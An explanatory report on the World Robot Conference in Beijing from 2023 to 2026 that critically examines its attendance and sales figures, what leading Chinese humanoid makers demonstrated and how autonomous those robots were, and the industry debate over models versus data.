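# The World Robot Conference in Beijing since 2023: attendance, humanoid robots and press coverage

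## What is the World Robot Conference, and how large has it been since 2023?

The World Robot Conference (WRC) is an annual robotics event in Beijing that combines a forum, a trade fair and a competition. It began in 2015. The recent editions have all taken place in August at the Beiren Etrong International Exhibition and Convention Center, in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area. This industrial district in the suburb of Yizhuang is usually called Beijing E-Town.

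The Chinese Institute of Electronics, a professional society, hosts the conference with the World Robot Cooperation Organization and also runs the secretariat. The state is closely involved. World Robot Conference's *Handbook* (2024) lists Beijing's economy and information technology bureau and the E-Town administration as supporters, and the Institute's president, Xu Xiaolan, is a former vice-minister of industry. World Robot Conference's *Handbook* (2023) listed the Beijing government, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the China Association for Science and Technology ahead of the Institute. The ministry and the association have since dropped off the list of organising bodies, but the minister and the association's president still attended the 2025 opening, along with Beijing's mayor and Party secretary, according to Beijing Daily's *World Robot Conference 2025 Opens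 in Beijing* (2025).

The forum is a conference where officials, academics and company heads give talks. In 2024 it had three days of main sessions and 26 themed forums on subjects from surgery to farming. The World Robot Expo fills the exhibition halls. In 2024 it admitted press and trade visitors for one afternoon and the public for four days, with separate morning and afternoon tickets. Tao reported in *WRC 2026 to open in Beijing with record global participation* (2026) that by 2026 the organisers had split the programme into themed days for product releases, procurement, developers and the general public.

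The World Robot Contest is mostly a competition for children and teenagers. World Robot Conference (2024), a slide deck for journalists, gives an expected total of over 13,000 contestants in more than 7,000 teams on site, and the same two numbers for the youth robot design contest alone. The brain-computer interface contest, in which people control machines through brain signals, had about 500 contestants, and a research challenge for robots that work alongside people had about 50. More than 4,000 teachers were expected to accompany the young contestants, which is relevant when interpreting attendance figures.

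Two other Chinese events are easy to confuse with this one. The World Humanoid Robot Games are a sports competition, also held in Beijing. According to CGTN's *World's first humanoid robot games wrap up in Beijing* (2025), 280 teams from 16 countries and regions took part in the first Games, which ended on 17 August 2025, five days after that year's conference. The conference's expo also stages robot football and boxing, which explains some of the confusion. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference takes place in Shanghai in July and is larger. China Daily's *Shanghai hosts heavyweight gathering of robots* (2025) reported that it had more than 800 companies and 70,000 square metres in 2025, compared with 220 companies and about 50,000 square metres for the Beijing conference.

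### Why humanoid robots moved to the centre

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body and either walks on two legs or rolls on a wheeled base (a "wheeled humanoid"). In 2023 humanoids were one attraction among several. Xinhua's *China's robot industry spurs world economic recovery* (2023) opened with lifelike figures of the Tang dynasty poets Li Bai and Du Fu, made by a firm whose machines are used in culture, tourism and education. Global Times' *2023 World Robot Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2023) put industrial robots for car production and logistics first. In 2024 the organisers gave humanoids their own zone and devoted much of the main forum's last afternoon to two panels about them.

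Part of the push came from Tesla, whose humanoid robot Optimus gave Chinese firms a benchmark. In *China's own Tesla Optimus?*, Jiang (2024) described the founder of the Shanghai start-up Agibot as aiming to rival Optimus. Jiang also found that Chinese manufacturers hoped to repeat the country's success in smartphones and electric cars.

Large AI models were a technical reason. Older robots followed fixed commands and handled ordinary speech poorly, and China Daily (2025) reported the view that models such as the one behind ChatGPT had changed this. The industry calls the wider field embodied AI, meaning artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. One common design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. A robot can also move well without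 any of this on board. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, and one exhibitor let visitors try such a system in 2024.

On the opening day of the 2023 conference, Beijing announced a 10-billion-yuan fund and subsidies for leading robot firms, Global Times reported. Late that year, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025. The 2024 forum programme included the E-Town administration head's release of a three-year plan for humanoid robots.

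### The figures, and how far they hold up

The numbers below come from the organisers, mostly as reported by the city government and state media. The organisers use "debut" to mean a product's first public showing.

| Edition | Dates | Exhibitors | Exhibits | Debuts | Humanoids | Forum guests | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16–22 August | 140+ or 160+ | nearly 600 | 50+ or 60 | no count found | 320+ | no count found |
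| 2024 | 21–25 August | 169 | 600+ | 60+ | 27 models or makers | 416 | no count found |
| 2025 | 8–12 August | 220 | 1,569 | 123 | 50 makers | 416 | 271,000 |
| 2026 | 19–23 August | 373 | 3,000+ | 311 | no count found | 1,000+ | 557,000 |

The event has clearly grown, but it is harder to say how fast because several of these columns change meaning from year to year.

Official pages give different exhibitor totals for 2023. The Beijing News' *World Robot Conference 2023 Opens in Beijing* (2023), on the city government's site, reports over 140 enterprises and more than 50 debuts. Xinhua, on the central government's site, reports around 160 exhibitors and 60 debuts. The exhibitor counts probably differ because the higher one includes research institutions, as China Daily's *2023 World Robot Conference ends* (2023) reports over 160 "enterprises and research institutions". The number of exhibitors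 grew in 2024 by about 20 percent from the lower count, or about 5 percent from the higher one.

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of exhibitors rose by 30 percent and the number of exhibits by about 160 percent, so the average exhibitor went from showing fewer than four products to showing seven. A photo caption in *10th World Robot Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2025), a Global Times article on the site of the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), gives the 1,500 exhibits as "up 25 percent", which cannot be right if the 2024 total was anywhere near 600. The article itself applies the 25 percent to companies, which roughly fits, so the caption writer seems to have applied it to exhibits by mistake.

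One possible reason for the jump is that the 2024 total appeared in a handbook printed for the event, while the 1,569 comes from the closing report, Beijing Municipal Government's *World Robot Conference 2025 Concluded with Impressive Results* (2025). Early and late counts can differ widely. In July 2026 Tao reported the organisers' forecast of more than 300 exhibitors, over 2,000 exhibits and more than 150 debuts. Six weeks later People's Daily Online's *2026 World Robot Conference opens in Beijing, 311 new products unveiled* (2026) reported 373 exhibitors, over 3,000 exhibits and 311 debuts. Since the number of debuts can double in six weeks, comparing one year's early estimate with the next year's final count means little.

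The humanoid figures for 2024 and 2025 may not count the same thing. According to the 2024 handbook, that year's conference would feature 27 models of humanoid robot, but according to the organisers' slide deck, it would feature 27 companies making them. Both could be true only if each company brought exactly one model, and Jiang reported that Agibot alone unveiled several. For 2025, Beijing Municipal Government's *World Robot Conference 2025* (2025) counted 50 companies. If the 27 were also companies, the number of makers nearly doubled in a year. If they were models, the two figures can't be compared. Either way, it is wrong to say that humanoids rose from 27 to 50, because nobody counted the robots in 2025.

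The counts of forum guests may also be unreliable. The city government's closing report for 2025 lists 416 experts, scholars and entrepreneurs, the same number as in the 2024 deck. Someone probably copied the old figure, though it could be a coincidence. *人形机器人全产业链制造能力已形成* (2026), in 新京报 (The Beijing News), reports over 1,000 guests for 2026, but that figure covers seven main forums and 71 accompanying events, so it may well be based on a wider definition.

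Of the conference's reported figures, attendance checks out best. Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) reported 557,000 in-person visits, up 106 percent, which implies about 270,000 in 2025. That is consistent with the 271,000 reported by 刘, 张 and 陆 (2025) in a newspaper article on the website of China's National Bureau of Statistics.

Both figures are counts of visits, though English-language reports tend to describe them as visitors. The Chinese unit is 人次, literally "person-times", which counts each attendance separately. 刘 and colleagues used it for 2025, and the state broadcaster 央视新闻 used it for 2026 in *从舞台炫技到逐步落地 机器人应用场景持续拓宽* (2026). A child who competes on three days, accompanied by a parent, can therefore add six to the total. The number of different people must be lower than 557,000, but these reports don't give enough information to estimate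 how much lower.

The doubling is also odd because the exhibition area hardly changed. 刘 and colleagues gave 50,000 square metres for 2025, and *黄仁勋女儿也来看，世界机器人大会不可错过的7大趋势* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gave nearly 50,000 for 2026. Spread over five days, the totals come to about 54,000 visits a day in 2025 and 111,000 in 2026. Either the halls were twice as busy or the second count included more people outside them. 智东西's reporters found the place packed, with children everywhere, many carrying a boxed toy robot dog that sold for about 200 yuan. Some exhibitors told them that there were relatively few potential customers in the first two days, and that many of those present were from the same trade or were members of the public who had come to look.

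No official count of visits for 2023 or 2024 seems to be in circulation in Chinese or English, though one may exist. Tao reported the organisers' figures of 50,000 for 2015 and 271,000 for 2025, but none for the years between. The World Robot Conference website has an undated counter of "1,300,000+" visitors, next to 1,240+ exhibitors. No single edition has come near 1,240 exhibitors, so the counter must add up several years. If it covers the nine editions before 2025, they averaged around 144,000 visits, well below the 2025 figure. 刘 and colleagues wrote that 1.3 million people had signed up for the 2025 conference, but this is probably the same running total described differently.

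The online figures are less reliable. 刘 and colleagues reported 52 million livestream views for 2025, up 62 percent from the year before. The city government reported 110 million for 2026, "up 94 percent", which implies about 57 million in 2025; from 52 million, the rise would be 112 percent. The short-video figures are consistent. Topic views rose 62 percent to 730 million in 2026, which implies 450 million in 2025, the same number 刘 and colleagues reported. The 2025 livestream figure was therefore probably revised or recounted by a new method.

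### How international is it?

The organisers' count of foreign visitors rose from 1,731 in 2025 to over 10,000 in 2026, according to the city government. Pakistan's state news agency, APP, called the 2026 figure a record in *World Robot Conference draws record foreign visitors amid expanded global engagement* (2026). 智东西's reporters also noticed many more foreign visitors, including people from companies and groups of students on study trips. Even so, 10,000 is under 2 percent of the 557,000 visits.

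The claims about foreign experts are less reliable. According to the article on CAST's site, the number of overseas scholars and experts rose from around 10 in 2024 to over 80 in 2025. But the organisers reported 74 guests from abroad, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan in their 2024 deck, and the printed programme for the first day of that year's main forum alone names 13 speakers from foreign institutions. The number may have grown from 74 to over 80, but it did not grow eightfold.

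Foreign industrial firms have taken part in the conference throughout this period. China Daily listed Yamaha Motor among the newcomers in 2023, Global Times spoke to a Hyundai Robotics manager that year, and ABB and Festo exhibited in 2025. Among the humanoids at the 2024 conference, however, Jiang found 27 Chinese designs and only one foreign one, Tesla's Optimus.

For 2026 the city government and 新京报 both reported 40 overseas enterprises, about one exhibitor in nine, without naming them. 新京报's word for "overseas", 境外, normally includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so the number of foreign firms may be smaller. Ownership also makes some companies hard to classify. KUKA, which exhibited robot arms in 2025, is a German robot maker owned by the Chinese appliance group Midea, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such companies count as foreign. Without a list of names, the figure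 of 40 doesn't show that many foreign makers of humanoids took part.

### Reports and the 2026 initiative on robots "for good"

The organisers also use the conference to release lists, reports and plans. In 2023 they announced ten frontier technologies in robotics. At the 2025 opening they released *人形机器人十大潜力应用场景* (2025), a list of ten promising uses for humanoid robots that starts with loading, unloading and moving goods in industry. In 2026 they released a report on the humanoid industry and a plan to select 1,000 sites or tasks worldwide each year for free robot trials.

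At the 2026 edition, the two host bodies also issued a Development Initiative on Intelligent Robots for the Positive and for Good, together with 268 international institutions and companies. As summarised in 新京报's *已闭幕的世界机器人大会，释放了哪些信号？* (2026), it commits them to fairly little that anyone could check. The signatories call for robots that improve people's well-being, provided that social safety and individual rights are respected. They also want ethical guidelines and safety standards, drawn up with many parties through internationally recognised mechanisms, and an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for innovation. 新京报 reported no deadline, prohibited uses or body to judge compliance.

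Much of the robot initiative's central sentence already appeared in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议). That document set out the same sequence for artificial intelligence: well-being as the goal, social safety and respect for rights as the condition, and development that always favours the progress of human civilisation. The robot version replaces "human rights and interests" with the rights and interests of the individual and adds a passage on guidelines and standards. This passage is the most practical part of the text, but the signatories have yet to write the rules it concerns.

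At the 2026 forum, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University called for safety and ethics to be built into how robots are designed, approved for the market and managed in use, backed by standards, tests and laws. Zhang Hong of the Southern University of Science and Technology called for assessments that match what the machines can do, and for public policy to protect old and poor people whom automation might shut out.

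## What did the leading makers show, and how much could their robots do unaided?

Unitree, UBTech, Agibot, Galbot and the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center showed the best-known Chinese humanoids at the conference. Most of the specifications below are the makers' own figures.

### Unitree

Unitree, a Hangzhou company that started with four-legged robots, brought its first humanoid, the H1, in 2023. China Daily's *Humanoids dominate spotlight at WRC 2023* (2023) gave its height as 1.8 metres, its weight as 47 kilograms and its speed as over 1.5 metres per second. Each leg had five degrees of freedom, meaning its joints allowed five independent directions of movement. Visitors had to watch a video at the stand to see the H1 take a kick and regain its balance within two steps, or sidestep slightly when it detected a person lifting a foot. The video showed that the robot had done this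 at least once, but not how often it fell over.

The G1, which Unitree showed in 2024, was much smaller, at 127 centimetres and 35 kilograms. KrASIA's *Humanoid robots take center stage at Beijing’s 2024 World Robot Conference* (2024) described it jogging at over 2 metres per second and twirling a baton. Unitree also brought back the H1 and showed four robot dogs.

In 2025 Unitree showed a newer humanoid, the R1, but the crowd preferred two upgraded G1s in a boxing ring, according to Xinhua's *China poised for further humanoid robot innovation, commercialization* (2025). The G1s punched, blocked and got up after knockdowns. Unitree's marketing manager, Liu Jinda, said boxing forces many joints to coordinate very quickly and gives developers useful experience with balance. *At WRC 2025* (Li, 2025) reported that the G1s fought "under human control". Li attributed them to Booster Robotics, which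 ran the robot football nearby, but Unitree makes the G1.

In 2026 Unitree's robots boxed and danced, and one played table tennis against a person (Castillo, 2026, *From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display*). Lucia (2026) reported in TechNode that a team from North China Electric Power University won the 40-kilogram final of a kickboxing tournament by remotely controlling a G1 against another G1 operated by Unitree's own team. Both sides used the same model, so the operators' skill probably decided the match.

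Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, showed more practical work in his forum speech, which 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026) transcribed. In an uncut video, a robot tidied a meeting room after someone had messed it up. A single AI model switched between seven or eight tasks and coped with interference. The robot was slow and a bit jerky, which Wang said was because it had to run the model at every step. In another demonstration, a robot generated movements from spoken instructions. The system took several seconds to recognise the speech, send it to the cloud, generate and check a movement, and send the movement back. Wang said the same words might produce slightly different movements on different days.

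### UBTech

UBTech, from Shenzhen, has concentrated on factory work. In 2024 its Walker S humanoid recognised boxes on a conveyor belt, picked them up and carried them to set places, KrASIA reported. It adjusted how stiffly its arms resisted force, a technique called variable impedance control, to handle the boxes precisely. A Walker S also inspected the tyres of an Audi in 60 to 80 seconds with over 99 percent accuracy, although KrASIA didn't give the number of trials. Shenzhen Daily's *SZ firms shine at World Robot Conference* (2024) reported that the Walker S series could also tighten screws and install parts.

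In Shine's *AI-powered robots steal the show at World Robot Conference in Beijing* (2024), Greg Ge, who led UBTech's work on motion control algorithms, said humanoids in car factories were about 20 percent as efficient as humans. Ge expected them to reach nearly 100 percent within one to two years.

Li reported that in 2025 the newer Walker S2 changed its own battery in three minutes, so it could in principle work around the clock. China IP News' *Inside What's New at the World Robot Conference* (2025) described a group of UBTech robots that handled goods from the warehouse to sorting.

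UBTech showed a larger group of robots in 2026. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots move from demonstrations to real-world applications* (2026) reported nearly ten of its Cruzr series robots on a mock production line, loading and unloading sheet metal and machined parts, and stacking boxes. 雷峰网's *WRC 2026 风向标* (2026) also reported more than ten Walker S2s moving and sorting goods together. UBTech's vice-president, Jiao Jichao, described this as a step towards a system that can schedule tasks and take over automatically when one robot fails.

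Jiao told Global Times (*From the stage to the shop floor*, 2026) that the robots ran continuously instead of in timed shows and no longer hung from an overhead rail. Continuous running is harder to stage than a two-minute routine, but it would be better evidence of what the robots can do unaided with a count of how often staff had to step in. Neither Global Times nor People's Daily Online reported one. They also gave no new efficiency figure, although Ge's deadline had just passed.

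### Agibot and Galbot

There is no sign that Agibot or Galbot exhibited in 2023. A former Huawei recruit had founded Agibot only that February, according to CNBC's *Tesla’s Optimus faces stiff humanoid competition at Beijing robot conference* (2024). China Daily mentioned neither company in its article on the 2023 humanoids, but it named only a few of the dozen or more on show, so the omission isn't conclusive.

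Agibot revealed five robots a few days before the 2024 conference and brought some of them to the event. CNBC reported that the company's advertisement presented them as salespeople, gallery guides and pickers of factory parts. Neither Li nor Xinhua described an Agibot demonstration in 2025. China IP News described a hip exoskeleton from a "Hangzhou Zhiyuan Research Institute" that year, and Zhiyuan is also Agibot's Chinese name. But the institute was attending the conference for the first time, so it appears to be a different company.

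At a forum it co-organised in Shanghai in July 2026, Agibot reported a success rate of 99.99 percent on an electronics production line, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青*. A production line repeats much the same task all day, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the robots would do elsewhere.

Galbot's main robot is a wheeled humanoid with two arms. In live demonstrations in 2024, it cleared a table, picked goods from shelves, restocked them and handled boxes. KrASIA reported that the robot's folding body could reach up to 2.4 metres and down to the floor. CNBC saw robots from Galbot and another little-known firm put products into baskets and fetch single cans of soda, and found some movements stiff and slow.

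Galbot staged a shop demonstration in 2025 and also brought a robot dog with a vision-language-action model. According to Li, the dog followed a target through dense crowds without a tether. Galbot showed shop work again in 2026, when a Galbot G1 (unrelated to Unitree's G1) recognised drinks on a shelf, picked them out and handed them over. 雷峰网 also reported that it folded T-shirts lying at random on a bed. Folding them is difficult because the mattress sinks and the cloth creases, so the robot has to keep judging where to pull next.

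The G1 also made breakfast. When someone moved the cup while the robot was pouring, Lucia wrote, it put the jug upright, found the cup and carried on. Lucia credited this to Galaxea AI, but the robots in that passage have Galbot's name, and 雷峰网 described the same breakfast demonstration at Galbot's stand. Galaxea AI (星海图) is a separate firm. Its R1 Lite made a bed on spoken request in 2025. In 2026 its robot fetched and packed a bottle of water in just over a minute, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026).

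### The Beijing centre and others

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center's robot, Tiangong, opened the 2024 conference by carrying the emblem onto the stage. KrASIA reported that the version shown, Tiangong 1.2 Max, was 173 centimetres tall and weighed 60 kilograms. Its developers trained it to walk and run by combining imitation of human movement with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. On the exhibition floor, it lifted boxes by copying an operator in motion-capture gear. Shine reported that it also took spoken commands and put objects where visitors asked.

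Tiangong 2.0 appeared as a host in 2025. The centre set up a small industrial scene at its stand, where some robots inspected power equipment, others sorted parts, and robotic arms picked out defective light bulbs. By 2026 Tiangong was checking electrical cabinets with a thermal imaging device, a job that can be dangerous for people because of the high voltage.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, brought its 52-kilogram humanoid CyberOne in 2023 and expected to use it in its own manufacturing. Ex-Robots makes animatronics, lifelike figures whose appeal is their faces and gestures rather than physical work.

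### Who or what was in control?

A robot at a trade fair may replay a movement that its developers prepared, follow a person's remote commands, or choose its actions based on what its sensors detect. These can overlap in a boxing match, where the operator presumably chooses the punch while the robot's software keeps it standing. Wang Xingxing said in 2026 that many ordinary movement demonstrations were trained beforehand, so a dance that looks spontaneous has usually been prepared.

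| Demonstration | Control | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 recovering from a kick, 2023 | Probably automatic balance, shown only on video | China Daily |
| Tiangong 1.2 Max lifting boxes, 2024 | Teleoperation | KrASIA |
| Tiangong placing objects on command, 2024 | Autonomous, by the maker's account | Shine |
| UBTech Walker S moving boxes, 2024 | Apparently autonomous | KrASIA |
| Galbot fetching goods, 2024 | Unclear | CNBC |
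| Unitree G1 boxing, 2025 | Remote control | Li |
| Galaxea R1 Lite making a bed, 2025 | Autonomous, according to the report | Xinhua |
| Unitree G1 kickboxing final, 2026 | Remote control | Lucia |
| Unitree table tennis, 2026 | Unclear | Castillo |
| UBTech robots working as a group, 2026 | Autonomous, by the maker's account | 雷峰网 |
| Galbot G1 making breakfast, 2026 | Probably autonomous | Lucia |

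The robot fights, which drew some of the biggest crowds, depended on human operators. For the practical tasks, most of the evidence that the robots acted on their own comes from the companies. CNBC wrote that at the 2024 conference it wasn't always clear whether a person was controlling a robot remotely, and a visitor in 2026 would often have had the same problem.

Interfering with a robot is a better test than watching it. Moving the cup in the breakfast demonstration rules out a fixed routine, but not a hidden operator, who could also have seen the cup move. RoboScience, another exhibitor in 2026, went further by letting visitors put their own objects on a table and give instructions in ordinary language, such as "place the cup to the left of the tissues". 雷峰网 reported quick responses but did not give a success rate.

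Even robots that work unaided may use little new AI. *In Depth* (Du and Ding, 2025), an article for the financial news group Caixin, cites a university professor at the 2025 conference who said that many robots supposedly able to "work" in factories relied heavily on older industrial technology, such as autonomous navigation along transport routes. The professor said that only a small part of their technology, such as recognising and grasping objects, was newer embodied AI. A robot that carries boxes across a hall by itself may therefore be doing something that warehouse vehicles did years ago. Mo Lei, a vice-president of the robot maker AI² Robotics, said in the same article that humanoids still needed manual tuning before they could do factory work.

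### Failures and progress

The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark compared the three conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found that few humanoids walked independently in 2023, robots needed handlers in 2024, and they made many blunders in 2025. At the 2023 conference, the developer Dataa Robotics had programmed its Cloud Ginger robots to play basketball, but they missed some of their shots.

In the best-known failure of 2026, Castillo of the Associated Press watched a helper robot with mechanical arms try for several minutes to fold a shirt, then stop without succeeding. Castillo doesn't name the maker. Galbot's robot folded T-shirts at the same event, so the task was evidently possible, but a visitor couldn't count on any given robot to manage it. Neither report gives the number of successful attempts, which a buyer would need to know.

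The robots' balance has improved. In 2023 a video showed the H1 recovering from a kick. A year later an employee of LimX Dynamics kicked the company's CL-1 humanoid in front of visitors, and it stayed on its feet. In 2025 the founder of Noetix Robotics repeatedly kicked his company's N2 from behind, and Li reported that it either stayed upright or recovered quickly when pushed over. The 2024 and 2025 demonstrations were live, with many witnesses, and are hard to explain as prepared routines because the robot has to react to a push as it happens.

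Unitree's humanoids have also become much faster. The H1 moved at 1.5 metres per second in 2023, though that figure was for walking. Wang Xingxing said that a Unitree humanoid passed 10 metres per second in April 2026, and that an unreleased robot had reached 12.65, faster than any human sprinter.

Robots have become better at handling objects, but this progress is harder to measure. The clearest case is Spirit AI's (千寻智能) demonstration of a robot tidying a living room, because 雷峰网 saw it twice. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the robot needed a new instruction after staff moved the laundry basket. A month later in Beijing, it adjusted without one. It also detected empty packaging that visitors had left on a table, and pushed a fridge door again when the first push didn't close it.

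### Are the models or the data to blame?

In 2025 the heads of three Chinese companies gave different explanations for why robots could run and box before they could reliably fold a shirt. They spoke to Caixin or at the conference forum, and Du and Ding reported their answers together.

Wang Xingxing thought the hardware was good enough but the AI models were not, and said they lagged far behind language models. He argued that adding more data, which had worked for chatbots, would not work for robots because their models couldn't use it effectively. He also doubted that vision-language-action models (VLAs) were the best design. Both views challenged much of the industry. Agibot, Galbot and Galaxea AI had launched VLAs, and some firms had set up "data factories" where workers operated robots or wore special equipment to record movements.

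Wang Qian, the head of X Square Robot, defended vision-language-action models (VLAs). He argued that any general-purpose robot model would have to include all three elements and should therefore be called a VLA, whatever its internal design. He thought decades of trial and error favoured a single "end-to-end" model, in which one network handles everything from the camera image to the movement. In his view, a shortage of high-quality real-world data was holding the field back.

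Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a VLA. If the term covers every model that turns images and instructions into actions, then Wang Xingxing presumably wants a VLA too, only a better one. The main disagreement is over whether more data would fix the existing designs.

Chen Jianyu, the founder of Robot Era, ranked model design first, data second and hardware third. He argued that the model determines what data a company needs, how much, and how efficiently the company can use it. Although his view doesn't tell a company which model to build, it seems the most persuasive of the three positions, because nobody can say whether there is enough data without knowing how the model uses it.

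By mid-2026 the debate had moved towards data. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) described data as the industry's central conflict that year, after a year of arguments about model design. Agibot's Yao Maoqing said in July that robotics had at least 10,000 times less data than the leading language models. He estimated that robots might need about 100 million hours of data before they could do common tasks out of the box. Wang Xingxing, who had dismissed piling up data a year earlier, said in his 2026 speech that the amount of AI depended on the amount of data, especially high-quality data.

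The argument about design continued, but the favourite was now the world model, an AI system that learns, largely from video, to predict how a scene will change, including as a result of the robot's own actions. 电子产品世界's *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* (2026) reported that Unitree had begun work on one in early 2024, shelved it after disappointing results and returned to it in 2025. Wang Xingxing therefore had an alternative in mind when he criticised VLAs.

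Chen Jianyu, whose company Robot Era had shown a vision-language-action (VLA) model sorting parcels in 2025, was also backing world models by June 2026, according to China.org.cn's *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up* (2026). He thought video contained much richer information about physical interaction than language did, but he named the lack of good data from working robots as a major obstacle.

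钛媒体's *世界模型站上风口，机器人距离“真正干活”还有多远？* (2026) reports that the case against VLAs came up again at a round table during the 2026 conference. Zhang Yufeng, the founder of a robotics start-up, said that models trained by imitation depend on having enough examples and develop something like muscle memory, without much understanding of the physical world. Some companies have started to combine the approaches. Galbot's newer model predicts what will happen and decides what to do. X Square's model handles vision, language and action in one network. 雷峰网 thought the company's parcel-sorting robot was anticipating events when it turned over a box whose label it couldn't see, apparently after detecting a slight bump on the side.

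Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) disagreed about whether robots need vast amounts of data. Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the chip maker Moore Threads, told the 2026 conference that robot models were at least five years behind language models and that the next big advances would take thousands or even tens of thousands of graphics processors, which his company sells. Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich said that teaching robots the purpose of a task takes much less data than having them copy every movement. His team tries to do this by having robots watch people slice bread or sort oranges.

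Wang Xingxing said in 2026 that a robot with enough training in one fixed setting can succeed almost every time, but that its success rate drops sharply when the objects or surroundings change a little. He said the robot usually gets the general movement right, then fails in the last few centimetres or millimetres, when its hand is nearly around the object and it can't correct a small error by touch. Language models don't have this problem, he said, because their text input and output are exact, while a robot's every movement differs slightly from the movement its model specified.

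He said the industry will have had its "ChatGPT moment" when a robot can complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places, from spoken or written instructions alone. In August 2025 he had compared the state of the field to the period one to three years before ChatGPT's release. A year later, he thought reaching that point would take another two to three years if progress was fast, and five or even ten if it wasn't.

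## Were the robots sold and put to work?

Most of the items sold at the 2025 conference were not humanoids. Beijing Municipal Government reported that buyers spent over 200 million yuan on 19,000 "robots and related products". It also reported that companies secured 1.481 billion yuan in financing, but that money came from investors and is not evidence of demand for the robots.

The items sold for an average of about 10,500 yuan each. The cheapest humanoid on show was Unitree's R1, which started at 39,900 yuan (Shi, 2025, *Taking the pulse of China's humanoid robot push at WRC 2025*). Even if buyers had spent all 200 million yuan on R1s, they would have bought only about 5,000, so roughly 14,000 of the items must have been something else. Robot dogs, exoskeletons and educational robots were available for less.

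### Robot Mall and the consumption festival

The sales total appears to come from the E-Town Robot Consumption Festival, a promotion the district ran from 2 to 17 August 2025 at the conference venue, in six shopping centres and online. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Robot Consumption Festival Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) listed subsidies of up to 1,500 yuan for individuals and 250,000 yuan for companies. The individual subsidy covered less than 4 percent of the price of an R1. The coupons also covered souvenirs and food cooked by robots, so "related products" may be a broad category.

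Robot Mall, which opened on 8 August, was the festival's showroom for business customers. It is modelled on China's "4S" car dealerships, which combine sales, service, spare parts and customer surveys. Global Times' *World's First Humanoid Robot 4S Store Opens in Beijing* (2025) described four floors totalling about 4,000 square metres: humanoids on the first, robots to play with on the second, repairs and diagnostics on the third, and rooms for negotiating deals on the fourth. A robot restaurant next door doubles as a place for developers to test machines and collect data.

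China Daily's *World's first robot consumer festival delivers impressive result* (2025) gave much higher totals of over 330 million yuan and over 190,000 units for the whole festival. The sales figure is higher because the festival continued for five days after the conference closed and because the figure includes sales in local business districts, presumably including some ordinary shopping and meals.

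The later figure of 190,000 units is harder to believe. If the earlier figure of 19,000 was right, customers would have had to buy another 171,000 items within days for about 130 million yuan, or 760 yuan each. That might be possible if the later count included cheap toys and souvenirs. But 190,000 is exactly ten times 19,000, and the two numbers are written 19万 and 1.9万 in Chinese, so someone probably left out the decimal point.

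Shi reported that the online retailer JD.com committed over 10 billion yuan to help 100 robot brands each reach annual sales of 1 billion yuan within three years. If they all succeeded, their combined annual sales would be 100 billion yuan, a third of the 2025 revenue Xinhua reported for China's entire robotics sector.

### What a humanoid costs

*Humanoid Robots Need a Job* (Du and Ding, 2025) reports that robots that box and dance typically cost under 100,000 yuan, while those that fold clothes or make coffee cost up to 500,000. Hands account for part of the difference. One maker of coffee robots tried hands at around 10,000 yuan each, but they couldn't do the job, and it had to pay 50,000.

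Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, and Castillo, at that year's conference, reported a similar spread of prices. UBTech's robots are the most expensive in the table. Their average price is the 820.6 million yuan of revenue in UBTECH's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* divided by the 1,079 full-size humanoids the company sold, so it includes services as well as the machines.

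| Robot | Price in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1, 2025 | from 39,900 | Shi |
| UBTech emotional-care humanoid, 2026 | 168,000 | Castillo |
| EngineAI full-size humanoid, basic edition, 2026 | 180,000 | Chan |
| Digit Huaxia Xing Xing Xia, 2025 | from 198,000 | Du and Ding |
| Matrix Robotics MATRIX-3, 2026 | about 670,000 ($99,000) | Chan |
| UBTech full-size humanoids, 2025 average | about 760,000 | UBTECH |

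The average price of a humanoid robot worldwide was just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from around $37,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported by Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Some of that fall may come from customers buying smaller robots.

### What the makers promised in 2024

At the 2024 conference, UBTech's project manager, Sotirios Stasinopoulos, said the company aimed to start mass manufacturing in 2025, which would mean up to 1,000 robots working in factories (Li and Krolicki, 2024, *China's robot makers chase Tesla to deliver humanoid workers*).

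UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to The Bamboo Works' *Full Truck Alliance does infrastructure*. Nearly all of those sales came in the second half of the year. The company sold 921 in the first half of 2026, a rise of 1,946.7 percent according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026), which means it had sold only 45 in the first half of 2025. UBTECH (2025) announced the start of mass delivery of its Walker S2 in mid-November, so most of the robots can't have been in a factory for long by the end of the year. Some weren't meant for production lines, because the company also had orders from centres that collect training data.

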